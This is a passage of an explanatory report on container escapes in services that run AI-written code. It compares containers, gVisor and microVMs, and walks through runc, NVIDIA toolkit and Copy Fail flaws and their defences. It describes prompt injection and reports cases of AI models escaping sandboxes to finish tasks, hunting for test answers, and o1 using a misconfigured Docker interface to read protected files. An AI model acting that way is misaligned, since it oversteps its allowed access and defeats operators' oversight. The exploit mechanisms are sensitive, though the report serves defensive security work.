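# Container escapes by AI-generated code on shared servers, and the case for stronger isolation

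## Containers, virtual machines and code written by AI

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the computer they run on. A container escape occurs when code inside a container gains access that the isolation should have denied, either to the computer or to another container. Such escapes are older than today's AI systems, but they matter more now because AI systems write programs and run them within seconds, often on servers that hold many customers' data, and usually nobody reads the code first. Engineers have several ways to build a sandbox, which is any restricted environment for untrusted code, and they disagree about how strong it needs to be.

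When a shop owner uploads a sales spreadsheet to an AI assistant and asks which products sell badly in winter, the model behind the assistant writes a short Python program to find out. The service copies the spreadsheet into a sandbox on one of its servers, runs the program there and passes the output back to the model, which uses it to write an answer. If the program crashes, the model can rewrite it and run it again until it works. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the documentation for one such service, describes this loop. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documents a similar service for the company's Claude models, in which programs run in a container with one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet access. Each request gets a new container unless the customer asks for an earlier one.

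Giving each 5 GiB sandbox its own server would waste most of the machine. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) describe the system beneath Lambda, Amazon's service for running customers' short programs on demand. They calculated that a server with a terabyte of memory could hold up to 8,000 of the smallest Lambda programs. By the same arithmetic, it could hold about 200 of the 5 GiB sandboxes. A tenant is a customer or user whose code and data share a machine with other people's. The shop owner's fellow tenants may include a competitor, or someone who opened an account to attack the service.

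### The kernel and the container

Every program on the server depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and the network. To read a file from disk, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The processor switches from the program's code to the kernel's, and the kernel checks whether the program may have the file, fetches the data and returns control to the program. Kernel code can control the whole machine. If a fault in the handling of a system call lets a program overwrite the wrong piece of memory, the program may gain that control too. *Security Model*, the threat model for Google's open-source sandboxing system gVisor, describes such faults as the most common way to break into the kernel and attributes them partly to C, the error-prone language in which most kernels are written. A reported fault normally receives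 a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, such as CVE-2026-31431.

A system's attack surface is the set of code paths that an attacker can reach, and the kernel's is large. Agache and colleagues report that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, and they cite a finding that a typical installation of Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, needs 224.

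A container's processes run on the kernel of the host, meaning the physical machine and its operating system, rather than on a kernel of their own, and they can see less of the system than other programs can. A program called the container runtime, most commonly runc, sets up these restrictions using several separate Linux features and starts the processes.

Namespaces control what a process can see. A program in a container that lists running processes, network connections or user accounts sees only the container's own. A user namespace makes the administrator (root) inside the container an unprivileged user on the host. Docker, which popularized containers, supports user namespaces but leaves them off by default. Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container can use. They keep one tenant from taking resources the others need, but according to Docker's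 documentation, they don't prevent one container from accessing another's data.

Capabilities split the administrator's powers into separate permissions, so that a process can, for example, open a restricted network port without also being able to load new code into the kernel. Docker removes most of them by default. Seccomp limits which system calls a process may make, and Agache and colleagues consider it the most important security boundary a container has. However, every call it blocks may break some legitimate program. Choosing which calls to block is harder for a service that runs AI-generated code than for an operator who runs one familiar web server, because the service cannot know what the next program will need.

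The container's files come from an image, a stack of read-only layers: a basic Linux system, then Python, then the data-analysis libraries. Each container has its own thin writable layer on top. A host that runs a hundred containers from one image normally stores the read-only layers once. The kernel also keeps recently read file contents in an area of memory called the page cache, and containers that read the same layer read the same cached copy. This saves a lot of memory, but it also means that two unrelated tenants may be using the same bytes, and only the kernel's rules stop one from changing what the other reads.

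The weakness in all of these restrictions is that the programs they restrict still interact with the kernel that enforces them. When Google Cloud introduced gVisor, it explained that applications in traditional containers make system calls directly to the host kernel, as any other program does. gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes the workload as "only one system call away from host compromise". Google has an alternative to promote, but the structural point is not in dispute. Docker's own list of areas to consider in a security review begins with the kernel.

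### The virtual machine and the four layers

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The system inside it is called the guest. When the shop owner's Python program opens a file in a VM, the system call goes to the guest's kernel, which only that sandbox uses, and not to the host's.

The processor enforces much of a virtual machine's isolation. Modern chips have a special mode for guests, in which the guest's kernel can manage what looks like its own memory while the hardware confines it to the portion the host has assigned. When the guest does something it cannot complete alone, such as accessing its simulated disk, the processor suspends it and passes control to the hypervisor, which on Linux is KVM, a part of the host's kernel. KVM handles some of these events itself and passes others to the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that creates the VM and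 simulates its devices. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor are monitors that produce microVMs, which have very few devices and so start quickly and use little memory.

The design assumes that an attacker may take over the guest's kernel. The attacker would then control one virtual machine, but would still need to find a flaw in the monitor, KVM or the processor to reach anything else.

gVisor sits somewhere between the container and the VM. It is a kernel written as an ordinary program, and it answers a container's system calls itself so that few reach the host's kernel.

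*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) divides each of these designs into four layers: the code, the guest kernel if there is one, the program that mediates between sandbox and host, and the host kernel.

| Layer | Ordinary container | gVisor | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Each tenant's own | Each tenant's own | Each tenant's own |
| Guest kernel | None | One gVisor kernel per sandbox | One full kernel per VM |
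| Mediating program | Container runtime, mostly active during set-up | The same gVisor program | Virtual machine monitor, with KVM |
| Host kernel | Shared; the code calls it directly | Shared; gVisor makes a limited set of calls to it | Shared; reached through the monitor and KVM |

Tenants on one server share the host kernel under every design, including virtual machines. The designs differ in how much of that kernel a tenant's code can reach, and in how many other safeguards must fail before it can reach the rest.

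Andronchik and Lokhmakov showed this difference by checking the kernel version inside five sandbox products running on one Linux server. The three microVM products each reported their own kernel, and gVisor reported a synthetic one. The product built on runc reported the host's exact version, so a known flaw in that kernel that ordinary programs can trigger is also present inside the sandbox. The study assumes a single operator running untrusted code on its own machines and excludes attacks by one tenant on another. Its layers describe a shared service equally well, but the products' scores need more care when applied to one.

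Product names are a poor guide to the kind of isolation in use. OpenAI calls the place where its models run Python a "container" but defines it as a fully sandboxed virtual machine. Anthropic's chat product, claude.ai, also runs code in a container, which *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account Anthropic published in May 2026, identifies as a gVisor container.

### Why the code counts as untrusted

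An attacker has to break into an ordinary web server before running any code on it. On an AI service that runs code, an attacker can skip that step, because running code is what the service is for. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats execution inside the container as "granted by design" and tests whether the code can get out.

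Isolation matters because code written by AI is not reliably benign, partly because models make mistakes. *LACUNA* (2026), which proposes a way to check model-written code before it runs, assumes that even an honest model is "an unreliable programmer" whose code may access resources it shouldn't. Models also do things nobody asked for. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, reports a measurement in which models took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. Such actions are far less serious than attacking a kernel, but they show that the user's request doesn't reliably predict what the program will do.

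Hostile code can also come from users, since anyone with an account can ask the model to write it, or paste it in and ask the model to run it. *CIBER* (2026), a security benchmark for AI systems that run code, treats both the user's prompt and manipulated outside material as channels of attack.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in outside material, such as a document, web page or code file, and the model follows them when it reads the material. The shop owner's spreadsheet, for example, might have come from a supplier with a line of instructions in white text in an empty column. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that developers are trying to separate instructions from data in a technology that inherently doesn't distinguish between them. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt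 injection risks* reports that the agency thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent such attacks.

Injection success rates vary widely. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on harmless coding requests. When the surrounding code contained planted insecure instructions, 77% to 92% of completions had a security weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 2% to 5% without them. These tests measured vulnerable code, which is easier to induce than an attack on the server. Anthropic reported much lower rates for its Claude Opus 4.7 on one benchmark, where single injection attempts succeeded about 0.1% of the time and attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5% or 6% of the time. An attacker needs only one success, and even at a 0.1% rate, attacks could succeed regularly on a service that handles millions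 of requests.

The last reason is that, even without an attacker, a capable model may get around an obstacle in a way its developers did not foresee. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Marchand and colleagues report that during a hacking exercise in OpenAI's 2024 testing of o1, the model came across a Docker control interface on the host that its testers had accidentally left misconfigured. In pursuit of the goal it had been given, o1 used the interface to start containers and read protected files.

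In each of these cases, the server receives a Python file, and inspecting the file will not reliably reveal which case it is. This is the practical argument for treating all AI-generated code as untrusted, however well the model behaves on average. Limiting what the code can reach works the same way regardless of who or what is behind it.

### Three harms and four positions

A sandbox can fail to protect people in three ways, and a barrier that stops one may do nothing about another.

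The code may reach the host, which is the worst outcome on a server full of ordinary containers because whoever controls the host's kernel can read every tenant's files and memory.

The code may reach another tenant with or without compromising the host. gVisor (2019) lists both spying on neighbouring processes and attacking them among the things a sandbox should prevent. Because tenants share a processor, code can sometimes infer a neighbour's data from tiny differences in timing, without escaping in the usual sense. Neither gVisor nor a VM closes this side channel by itself. Carelessness can also expose one tenant to another. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing AI agents, warns that a sandbox which persists from one user to the next can carry contamination between their sessions.

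The code may also stay inside the sandbox and misuse what it can already reach. It can use any password stored there, and if the sandbox permits egress (network traffic that leaves it), the code can send the shop owner's spreadsheet to a stranger. Anthropic describes a case in which hidden instructions led Claude to upload a user's files to an attacker's account through a network address that the product had to allow. The code ran inside a VM and did not escape it, so stronger isolation between guest and host would not have prevented the upload.

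Marchand and colleagues observe that large AI providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software relies on standard Docker containers. There are four competing positions, but a service can combine them, so the argument is mostly about what to do first and what is worth paying for.

- Harden containers: Docker describes its containers as "by default, quite secure", and on this view careful configuration and prompt patching make them adequate for most work.
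- Use gVisor: gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* argues that standard containers lack isolation and that microVMs cost too much in idle memory and slow starts, so a separate kernel in software is the better bargain.
- Put each sandbox in a virtual machine: this is the design that AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, chose for Lambda MicroVMs, a service it launched in June 2026 for running code supplied by users or by AI.
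- Secure networks and credentials first: without network isolation, Anthropic warns, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files such as login keys, and on this view that is the likelier loss, whichever kernel the code runs on.

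## How code gets out of a container

Code can escape a container because of a bad configuration, a bug in how the runtime creates or enters the container, or a flaw in the host kernel. Much of the disagreement among the four positions is over how much weight to give each cause. A careful operator can prevent bad configuration, but runtime and kernel bugs are other people's mistakes, and the operator may not learn of them before attackers do.

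### Misconfiguration

Docker's privileged mode removes most of the restrictions that separate a container from the host. Code in a privileged container has all of the administrator's capabilities and can use the host's devices, including its disks. It can bypass the permissions on the host's files by reading and writing the disks directly. Operators turn this mode on when a program that needs special hardware, or has to run its own containers, keeps failing with a permissions error.

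Exposing Docker's control socket has much the same effect. Docker runs on the host with root privileges, and other programs send it requests through the socket, a communication channel that looks like a file. Tools that build or manage containers need this channel, so operators sometimes make the socket available inside the tool's container. Any code in that container can then use Docker to start a second container with any settings, including access to all the host's files. This doesn't require a software failure, because the operator authorized such requests by exposing the socket. The interface that o1 found during OpenAI's testing gave it the same control of Docker through a network connection.

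The risk from a writable host folder depends on what it contains. Operators attach host folders to a container so that files survive when the container ends, or so that two programs can share them. Attaching a folder of project files does little harm, but if the folder holds the host's own settings or scheduled jobs, code in the container can change what the host does.

Marchand and colleagues place all three mistakes in the two easiest grades of their 18-task escape benchmark, meaning less than half an hour's work for a security professional who knows containers. They say that such mistakes arise in developer tools, improvised test set-ups and fast-moving agent prototypes. Their own project supports this. Although they were specialists working on this problem, they found four unintended ways out while building the benchmark, two of which used default login credentials in the virtual machine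 around the container.

Misconfiguration is a weak argument for replacing containers, because an operator can also attach a sensitive host folder to a virtual machine or leave a password inside it. The case for stronger isolation has to rest on escapes that can happen even when the container is configured correctly.

### Mistakes in the runtime

To create a container, runc needs root privileges on the host. It holds them while handling files that a tenant may have supplied and before all of the container's restrictions are in place. A similar risk arises when runc enters a running container to start another command. Its serious flaws come from these two situations, and in each flaw runc exposed or followed a reference that should have stayed inside the container but led to something belonging to the host.

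Sarai (2019), a runc maintainer, reported in the advisory *CVE-2019-5736* that a malicious container could overwrite the host's copy of runc, the program that starts containers. Linux lets a process see which program file another process is running, so when runc entered a container, the code inside could reach runc's file on the host. The host would later run the altered program as root. The attack worked only if someone started a container from the attacker's image, or ran any command in a container that the attacker had already been able to modify.

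Docker's usual extra protection comes from AppArmor and SELinux, Linux security modules that restrict what each program may access, on top of the normal file permissions. The default AppArmor rules did not block the attack, and neither did the default SELinux rules for one of Fedora's two Docker packages. User namespaces, which Docker leaves off by default, did block it, as long as the host's root account was not mapped into the container.

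Sarai (2024), in *runc*, explains that the 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-21626, arose because the runtime left open a file reference to the host, which the container's code could then take over. Namespaces did not prevent this because they control what a program can find by name, and a program that already holds an open reference does not need to look it up. User namespaces and SELinux reduced the damage this time but did not prevent the escape. Sarai knew of no general workaround other than running only trusted images and never using runc to start commands in existing containers.

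Three more flaws became public together in November 2025. Linux presents many of the kernel's settings as files in a directory called /proc. Writing to a few of these files can crash the host, or make its kernel run a program with full privileges outside any container. runc protects them by covering each one with a harmless file. In CVE-2025-31133, runc took the harmless file from inside the container, so an attacker who replaced it could make runc expose a dangerous file instead of hiding one. CVE-2025-52565 is nearly the same flaw in how runc sets up the container's console. CVE-2025-52881 let an attacker redirect the writes that runc itself makes with the host's privileges.

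The flaws were worse in combination. Default AppArmor rules would have stopped CVE-2025-31133, and default SELinux rules should have stopped CVE-2025-52565. Neither set of rules covered both flaws, and a host normally enforces only one set. But Sarai (2025) points out in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that CVE-2025-52881 could prevent either kind of rule from applying to the container at all. An operator who checked each flaw separately would therefore have wrongly concluded that one of the three did not matter. User namespaces again protected against CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565. For CVE-2025-52881, Sarai recommends rootless containers, in which the runtime itself runs as an ordinary user, and expects them to block most of the harmful writes.

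CVE-2025-52881 is a more sophisticated variant of a 2019 flaw for which the maintainers had made only a limited fix. They had discussed the remaining weakness at conferences and were working on a fuller fix when the reports arrived. The eventual release contained more than 20 patches. Sarai calls the mistakes "very easy-to-make logic flaws", and two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar ones. LXC, an older container system, also appeared to have some, but its developers do not count them as security bugs because their policy is that a container without a user namespace is fundamentally insecure.

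Mistakes of this kind were still being found in 2026, though they vary widely in what they let an attacker do. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) describes how an image could make runc delete certain files or create links on the host. The flaw scores only 3.3 out of 10 for severity, and Docker users were safe because Docker happens to place a read-only layer over the affected location.

How much the November runc flaws matter to an AI service depends on what its tenants may supply. The flaws are most critical where people can run unvetted images, such as on a service where many tenants define their own containers, according to *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) from CNCF, the foundation that looks after much of the open-source software around containers. The attacks rely on how the container is set up, so a service that builds every image itself and accepts only programs from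 its tenants is much less exposed.

The runtime still matters for such a service. An AI agent's sandbox often stays alive while the model sends one command after another, and each command enters a container whose files previous commands may have changed. Running a command in such a container is one of the two situations in which the 2019 flaw was exploitable, and Sarai advised against it in 2024. Marchand and colleagues' benchmark passes commands to the model's container in this way.

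### The NVIDIA toolkit

AI platforms often need another piece of privileged software, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), but a container cannot normally use the host's GPUs, so operators install the toolkit to give it access. Part of the toolkit runs on the host while the container is still being set up, so it has the same problem as runc. Researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz have found two serious flaws in it.

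CVE-2024-0132 is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, a well-known class of bug. The toolkit looked up certain files inside the container and attached them in a later step, and an attacker's image could make the same name lead somewhere else in between. This exposed the host's entire file system inside the container. The file system was read-only there, but it included Docker's control socket, which accepts requests even when the disk around it can't be written to. Exposing this socket to a container is a classic misconfiguration, and here a software flaw had the same effect. Wiz used the socket to take over the host.

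NVIDIA needed a second patch because the first did not fully fix the problem. Wiz found several cloud providers vulnerable. In some cases, an attacker could take over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several tenants. Kubernetes is the most common system for running containers across many servers. The flaw also affected gVisor, although the attack's final step, through Docker's socket, needed adjustment on some systems. gVisor's separate kernel did not stop the attack because the mistake happened in a helper on the host.

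The 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a privileged helper on the host inherited environment variables from the container image. These are named settings that a program reads when it starts, and some of them influence what code it loads. Whoever wrote the image could therefore run code on the host as root with three lines of image-building instructions. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and Wiz considers the danger greatest on services where customers run their own AI containers on shared GPUs. Wiz says similar escapes had earlier given its researchers access to sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two companies that host AI models and other software.

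A service whose sandboxes have no GPU does not need the toolkit, so it avoids both flaws. Most sandboxes for AI-generated code probably have no GPU, since tasks such as adding up a shop's sales do not need one. The risk is mainly to platforms that let customers run their own models.

### Copy Fail: a fault in the kernel

On 29 April 2026, researchers at the security company Theori disclosed CVE-2026-31431, a vulnerability they had found with the help of AI and named Copy Fail. It let an ordinary program that had permission only to read a file change the file's copy in the kernel's page cache, four bytes at a time.

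The flaw was in AF_ALG, an interface that lets programs use the kernel's cryptography. In 2017, kernel developers made part of it faster by letting an operation use the same memory for its input and output. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) explains how this went wrong. When the input came from a file, the kernel could save time by passing along the page cache's own memory instead of a copy, which allowed the operation to write to the cached file. One algorithm used its output area as scratch space and wrote four bytes past the proper end, into the cached file. Each design decision was reasonable at the time, and nobody noticed the problem with combining them for almost nine years.

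Suppose two tenants have containers on the same server. One runs a payments service and has hardened it carefully. The other runs scripts in a container made from the standard Python image, and an attacker has gained control of that container. The payments team built its image on top of the same Python image, so the host stores the Python layer once for both, even though the two images have different names and owners. In *Copy Fail*, Im (2026) demonstrated the attack with this arrangement for Xint, the research team that worked on the discovery.

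The attacker's container had no special privileges. Normally, when a program in a container changes a file in the shared Python layer, the kernel first copies the file to that container's writable layer, so other containers are unaffected. The Copy Fail attack bypassed the normal write procedure, so the kernel made no copy. Its four bytes went into the cached version of the file, which the attacker's container shared with a neighbouring container running a payments service. When that service next loaded the altered part of Python, it ran the attacker's version.

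Namespaces did not help because, as Im notes, no type of namespace gives a container its own page cache. Each tenant had a separate, correct view of the file system, but both views led to the same memory.

The attacker compromised the payments service without touching the host. The altered code ran inside the payments container as the payments program, so it could read whatever that program could, including card records, customer addresses and the database password. Taking over the host would have given the attacker more, but it wasn't necessary for stealing payment data. User namespaces offer limited protection against this kind of attack. *CVE-2026-31431* (dragonsreach.it, 2026) describes a test on rootless containers of the kind used by GNOME, the Linux desktop project, in which the kernel blocked the attacker's attempt to become root. Blocking that step does not necessarily stop an attacker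 from altering a file that a neighbouring container will run.

Tenants can also easily end up sharing a layer. Popular base images are public, so a tenant who may choose an image can choose one that the victim probably uses. If a service starts every AI sandbox from the same standard image, all the tenants on a host share all of that image's read-only layers.

Copy Fail also exposed the host, because it could write to cached pages even when they were read-only. After the 2019 flaw, runc's developers protected the program by making a fresh copy each time it entered a container. They later replaced the copy with a read-only view of the host's own file, which saved memory because every container could use the same cached pages. Im used Copy Fail to write to those pages and gain root on a server in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. Containers that monitor a server or collect its logs posed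 a similar danger, because they often have host folders attached, and making those folders read-only gives little protection against an attack that needs only read access.

#### Why scanners missed it

When a program changes a file in the normal way, the kernel marks the cached pages as changed and later writes them to disk. Copy Fail changed the cached pages without marking them, so the disk kept the original file. A scanner that examined the stored image or a snapshot of the server's disk read only the original bytes and detected no change.

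Accounts differ on whether a tool running on the live server would have done better. Im's list of defences marks file-integrity monitoring "No", and the University of Toronto also says that such checks continue to pass. The finders say on their website, copy.fail, that common integrity tools probably would detect the change, because these tools read files through the same page cache that programs use. Their explanation fits the mechanism better, at least for tools that read files in the normal way. There may be little time to detect the change, though. Once the kernel drops the altered page to free memory, or the server restarts, the clean file is loaded from disk again and the evidence is gone.

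#### What stopped it

Kata Containers is open-source software that runs each Kubernetes pod (a group of containers started as a unit) inside its own virtual machine.

| Defence | Did it stop Copy Fail? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning stored images | No | The image does not change |
| Scanning disks or snapshots from outside | No | The file on disk does not change |
| File-integrity monitoring on disk | No | The hash of the file on disk does not change |
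| Monitoring that checks the memory of running programs | Yes, in principle | The altered code is in memory |
| Monitoring of commands and new processes | Partly | It can catch what the attacker does afterwards, but not the write |
| Seccomp profile that blocks AF_ALG | Yes | The code cannot reach the faulty interface |
| gVisor | Yes | Separate kernel, no shared host page cache |
| Kata Containers | Yes | Each pod has its own kernel and page cache |
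| Managed microVM for each pod, such as Amazon's Fargate | Yes | Same as Kata Containers |
| Patched host kernel | Yes | The fault is gone |

The seccomp entry needs a qualification, because most people did not have the profile that stopped Copy Fail. Docker describes its default profile as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility", and before the disclosure it allowed containers to use AF_ALG. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* relays a summary saying that neither Kubernetes' default profile nor its "Restricted" security standard blocked the attack. Few ordinary programs need AF_ALG, so operators could have blocked it with little disruption, but most had no particular reason to until April 2026.

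According to Docker (2026), its engineers first tried to block AF_ALG in the default seccomp profile. But Linux also has an older system call that handles every kind of network and socket request and receives the details through a pointer to memory. Seccomp cannot read that memory, so it must allow all requests made through the call or none. The engineers blocked the call, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. In the next version they allowed the call again and blocked AF_ALG with AppArmor and SELinux, which check a request when the kernel acts on it. A host that uses neither module remains exposed until someone patches its kernel.

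The real remedy was to patch the kernel, which took time. Theori reported the fault on 23 March, and the kernel's developers committed a fix on 1 April. According to the finders' website, the major Linux distributions had released patched versions by the time the site published the attack program. But Docker, in an account dated 27 May, says that most distributions had no fix ready at disclosure and that Ubuntu still had none at the time of writing. The University of Toronto's notice, from the day after the disclosure, mentions 91 published attack programs and reports of real attacks. Even if the finders' account is right, for a time a correctly configured container with the standard settings did not protect one tenant from another.

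Copy Fail was also unusually reliable. Many kernel attacks depend on winning a race between two operations or must be tailored to an exact kernel version, and a failed attempt can crash the machine and alert its owner. Dirty COW, a 2016 flaw, involved such a race. Dirty Pipe, a 2022 flaw that corrupted the page cache in a similar way to Copy Fail, affected only kernels from version 5.8 onwards. The finders report that Copy Fail worked on the first attempt, with one short Python script, on every distribution they tested. Most kernel flaws would be harder to exploit. But Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* names two more from the same year, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia.

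### Why containers isolate less than virtual machines

Every tenant's code can call the kernel that separates the containers on a host, and that kernel is large because it has to serve every kind of program. AF_ALG had nothing to do with containers, and probably neither tenant in the example had heard of it, but their code could still call it. An attacker needs to find only one fault in the part of the kernel that tenants can reach, and that fault compromises the isolation of every tenant on the host.

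Inside a virtual machine whose kernel is unpatched, code can still use Copy Fail to alter cached files and become root in the guest. But no other tenant uses that guest's kernel or page cache, so the code would need a second fault to get out of the virtual machine.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how much of the host's kernel each design used for the same work. They loaded two common Python data-analysis libraries 100 times in each of the five products they tested and recorded which system calls reached the host.

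| Sandbox technology | Different system calls to the host |
|---|---|
| runc container | 62 |
| gVisor | 41 |
| libkrun microVM | 25 |
| Firecracker microVM | 13 |
| Cloud Hypervisor microVM | 8 |

These figures are for harmless code, so they understate the difference. In the runc container, the tenant's program makes the system calls itself and can try others at any time. With Firecracker, the monitor makes them, and a seccomp filter restricts it to 55 different system calls whatever the guest does. gVisor's filter allows 84. The researchers found no such filter on the processes they examined in the runc product, installed with its default settings.

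According to Marchand and colleagues, Britain's NCSC advises that a standard container runtime is generally not a strong security boundary on its own, and that operators should treat a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with containers inside it to remove unneeded privileges. Im also advises against relying on containers where tenants need firm separation. A virtual machine still depends on the host's kernel for some things, such as carrying its network traffic. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports an escape through that networking code in October 2026, on a test system that ran Firecracker as root without its usual restrictions.

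## The case for hardened containers

People who favour hardened containers argue that most escapes depend on either a configuration mistake or a kernel feature that the code can reach. They say an operator can remove both and still keep the low cost and fast starts that make containers attractive. They consider the remaining risk acceptable for much of the code that AI systems write, such as a program that totals one company's sales on that company's own server.

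Studies of past escapes give some support for hardened containers. In *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*, Reeves, Tian and colleagues examined 59 CVEs in 11 container runtimes from 2016 to March 2021. They found nine public exploits that got code out of a container, all of which worked because the runtime had exposed some part of the host inside it. When they added a user namespace, seven of the exploits failed. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security research, cites a study in which about 57% of 88 common vulnerabilities could breach a container with default settings. That study also found that capabilities, seccomp and modules such as SELinux did more than namespaces to stop attackers from gaining privileges. Although the default settings did badly, an operator can tighten the restrictions that helped most.

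### What each measure closes

Dropping capabilities blocks the escape routes that need an administrator's powers, such as attaching the host's disks. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Docker leaves a container 14 of 38 capabilities by default, and a program that reads a spreadsheet probably needs none of them. One of the 14 permits hand-made network packets, which a compromised container can use to attack its neighbours. Removing that capability is a more precise fix than blocking the system call that opens network connections, which would also break ordinary networking.

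Running the program as an ordinary user inside the container is simpler still. Two of the three runc flaws of November 2025 involved kernel settings files that only root can write to, and Sarai lists running as a non-root user as a defence against both. But Reeves and colleagues cite a finding that 58% of containers run as root.

A seccomp profile blocks access to certain kernel features, including ones with undiscovered flaws. Docker blocks io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, because flaws in it can let code break out of containers. It also blocks the kernel's store of passwords and keys, which containers share.

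An operator can go further and remove a feature from the host, which protects every container at once. Ubuntu's *fragnesia linux vulnerability fixes available* describes a stopgap for Fragnesia, one of the 2026 kernel flaws, that operators could use before the patch was available. It disables the parts of the kernel that handle IPsec, a system for encrypting network traffic. This breaks some virtual private networks, but a server that only runs sandboxes may not need IPsec. Anyone who had taken the same step against Dirty Frag, an earlier flaw, was already protected from Fragnesia. A July 2026 message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) reports that another kernel flaw could not be exploited on standard Oracle Linux images until the tester installed the necessary networking modules, which the images lacked.

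User namespaces limit what code can do after an escape. The kernel identifies users by number and maps the container's root, number 0, to an unprivileged user on the host. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* explains that each pod gets its own range of numbers, so code that escapes from one pod does not own another pod's files. Kubernetes (2025) argues that it is better to withhold root's privileges in the first place than to play "whack-a-mole" with all the ways root can escape. Kubernetes (2026) announced that the feature became generally available in April 2026. Whoever configures a pod still has to enable it.

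That still leaves the runtime itself running as root, which rootless containers avoid. Kubernetes has a feature that runs all the software managing containers on a server without root, and it moved to beta in September 2026 (Kubernetes, 2026). The announcement lists five earlier flaws, in runc and three other components, as examples of flaws whose damage this setup would confine to one ordinary account. It also suggests giving an AI coding agent its own account, with a rootless test cluster inside it, so that an agent deceived by something on the internet cannot break the host.

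SELinux and AppArmor apply rules that do not depend on which user runs a program. If a process escapes its namespaces as root, SELinux can still block it from the host's files because the process carries a container's label. These modules are a backstop for mistakes elsewhere, although an attacker could use CVE-2025-52881 to bypass their rules.

Read-only files block escapes through a writable host folder and make it harder for one command to tamper with files that a later command will use. They did not stop Copy Fail or the first NVIDIA flaw.

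Of these measures, only patching repairs the faulty code, and the others serve partly to provide protection until a patch arrives. Docker notes that updating its engine is often the fastest protection after a kernel flaw becomes public, because one update covers every container on the host and doesn't require restarting the machine.

### The OpenShift and Podman tests

In May 2026, Sean Rickerd attacked containers on OpenShift, a platform based on Kubernetes. Red Hat, which sells OpenShift, employs Rickerd as a technical marketing manager, so it had an interest in the outcome. The tests are still useful because Rickerd left the kernels unpatched and reported which control stopped the attack each time.

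Red Hat (2026) describes the Copy Fail test, first published on 4 May. The attack gave Rickerd root access inside the container within seconds. Rickerd then tried to enter the host's namespaces, switch to the host's file system, load a kernel module and exploit control groups, but every attempt failed. Rickerd warns that the result might have been different for a pod that an administrator had deployed in the cluster's default project.

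The second test used Fragnesia, which corrupts the page cache as Copy Fail does but is in the kernel's IPsec code. An ordinary program can reach that code only by creating its own user namespace, where it counts as an administrator of a private network. Red Hat reports testing three configurations, from the default to one that Rickerd made deliberately dangerous.

dragonsreach.it tested Copy Fail on Podman, a container system that can run without root privileges. GNOME uses rootless Podman on its runners, the machines that automatically build and test code for the project, and these resemble an AI service in that they run whatever program arrives next. The author copied the runners' set-up in a virtual machine rather than attacking the live ones, and turned seccomp off in order to trace the attack, so seccomp played no part in the result.

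| Attack and system | Container's settings | How far it got | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail on OpenShift | Slightly looser than a strict standard profile, in a user namespace | Root inside the container | User namespace, missing capabilities, SELinux and OpenShift's pod rules |
| Fragnesia on OpenShift | Default | Could not create a user namespace | OpenShift's default pod rules and SELinux |
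| Fragnesia on OpenShift | Running as root | Could not complete the namespace operations | SELinux |
| Fragnesia on OpenShift | Privileged, running as root, seccomp off | Created a user namespace but gained no powers in it | SELinux, which blocked the mapping of user numbers |
| Copy Fail on rootless Podman | Copied from GNOME's runners, seccomp off | Root inside the container | User namespace: the container's root was an ordinary user on the host |

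In the Podman test, the attacker became root inside the container unless a tracing tool was attached, in which case the kernel blocked the change. But the container's root was user 1000 on the host, an account that cannot change system files or touch other users' processes.

The Fragnesia test in a privileged container is weaker evidence than it looks, because code in such a container can normally use the host's disks and a real attacker would have had little need for a kernel flaw. Rickerd also writes that the same defences were holding against DirtyDecrypt, a related flaw that became public as the article was being finished, but doesn't report testing them against it.

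A bigger objection is that the attack altered a cached program file in both Copy Fail tests, and its failure to take over the host afterwards does not show that the file stayed intact for other containers. Rickerd does not report checking this, and the escape attempts in the article do not include the route through shared pages that Im used to reach the host.

The person who published the Podman test conceded the point a day later, but replied that attacking neighbouring containers takes more work. The attacker has to know which images the host's other containers use, whether those images contain a suitable program and whether another job will run it. This is a fair answer for a build server with many different images, but a poor one for an AI service that starts every sandbox from the same Python image, because the attacker can learn what the neighbours are using by looking around their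 own sandbox. An operator could give each tenant a separate copy of the image's files, but would lose the memory savings from sharing them.

### The dispute over user namespaces

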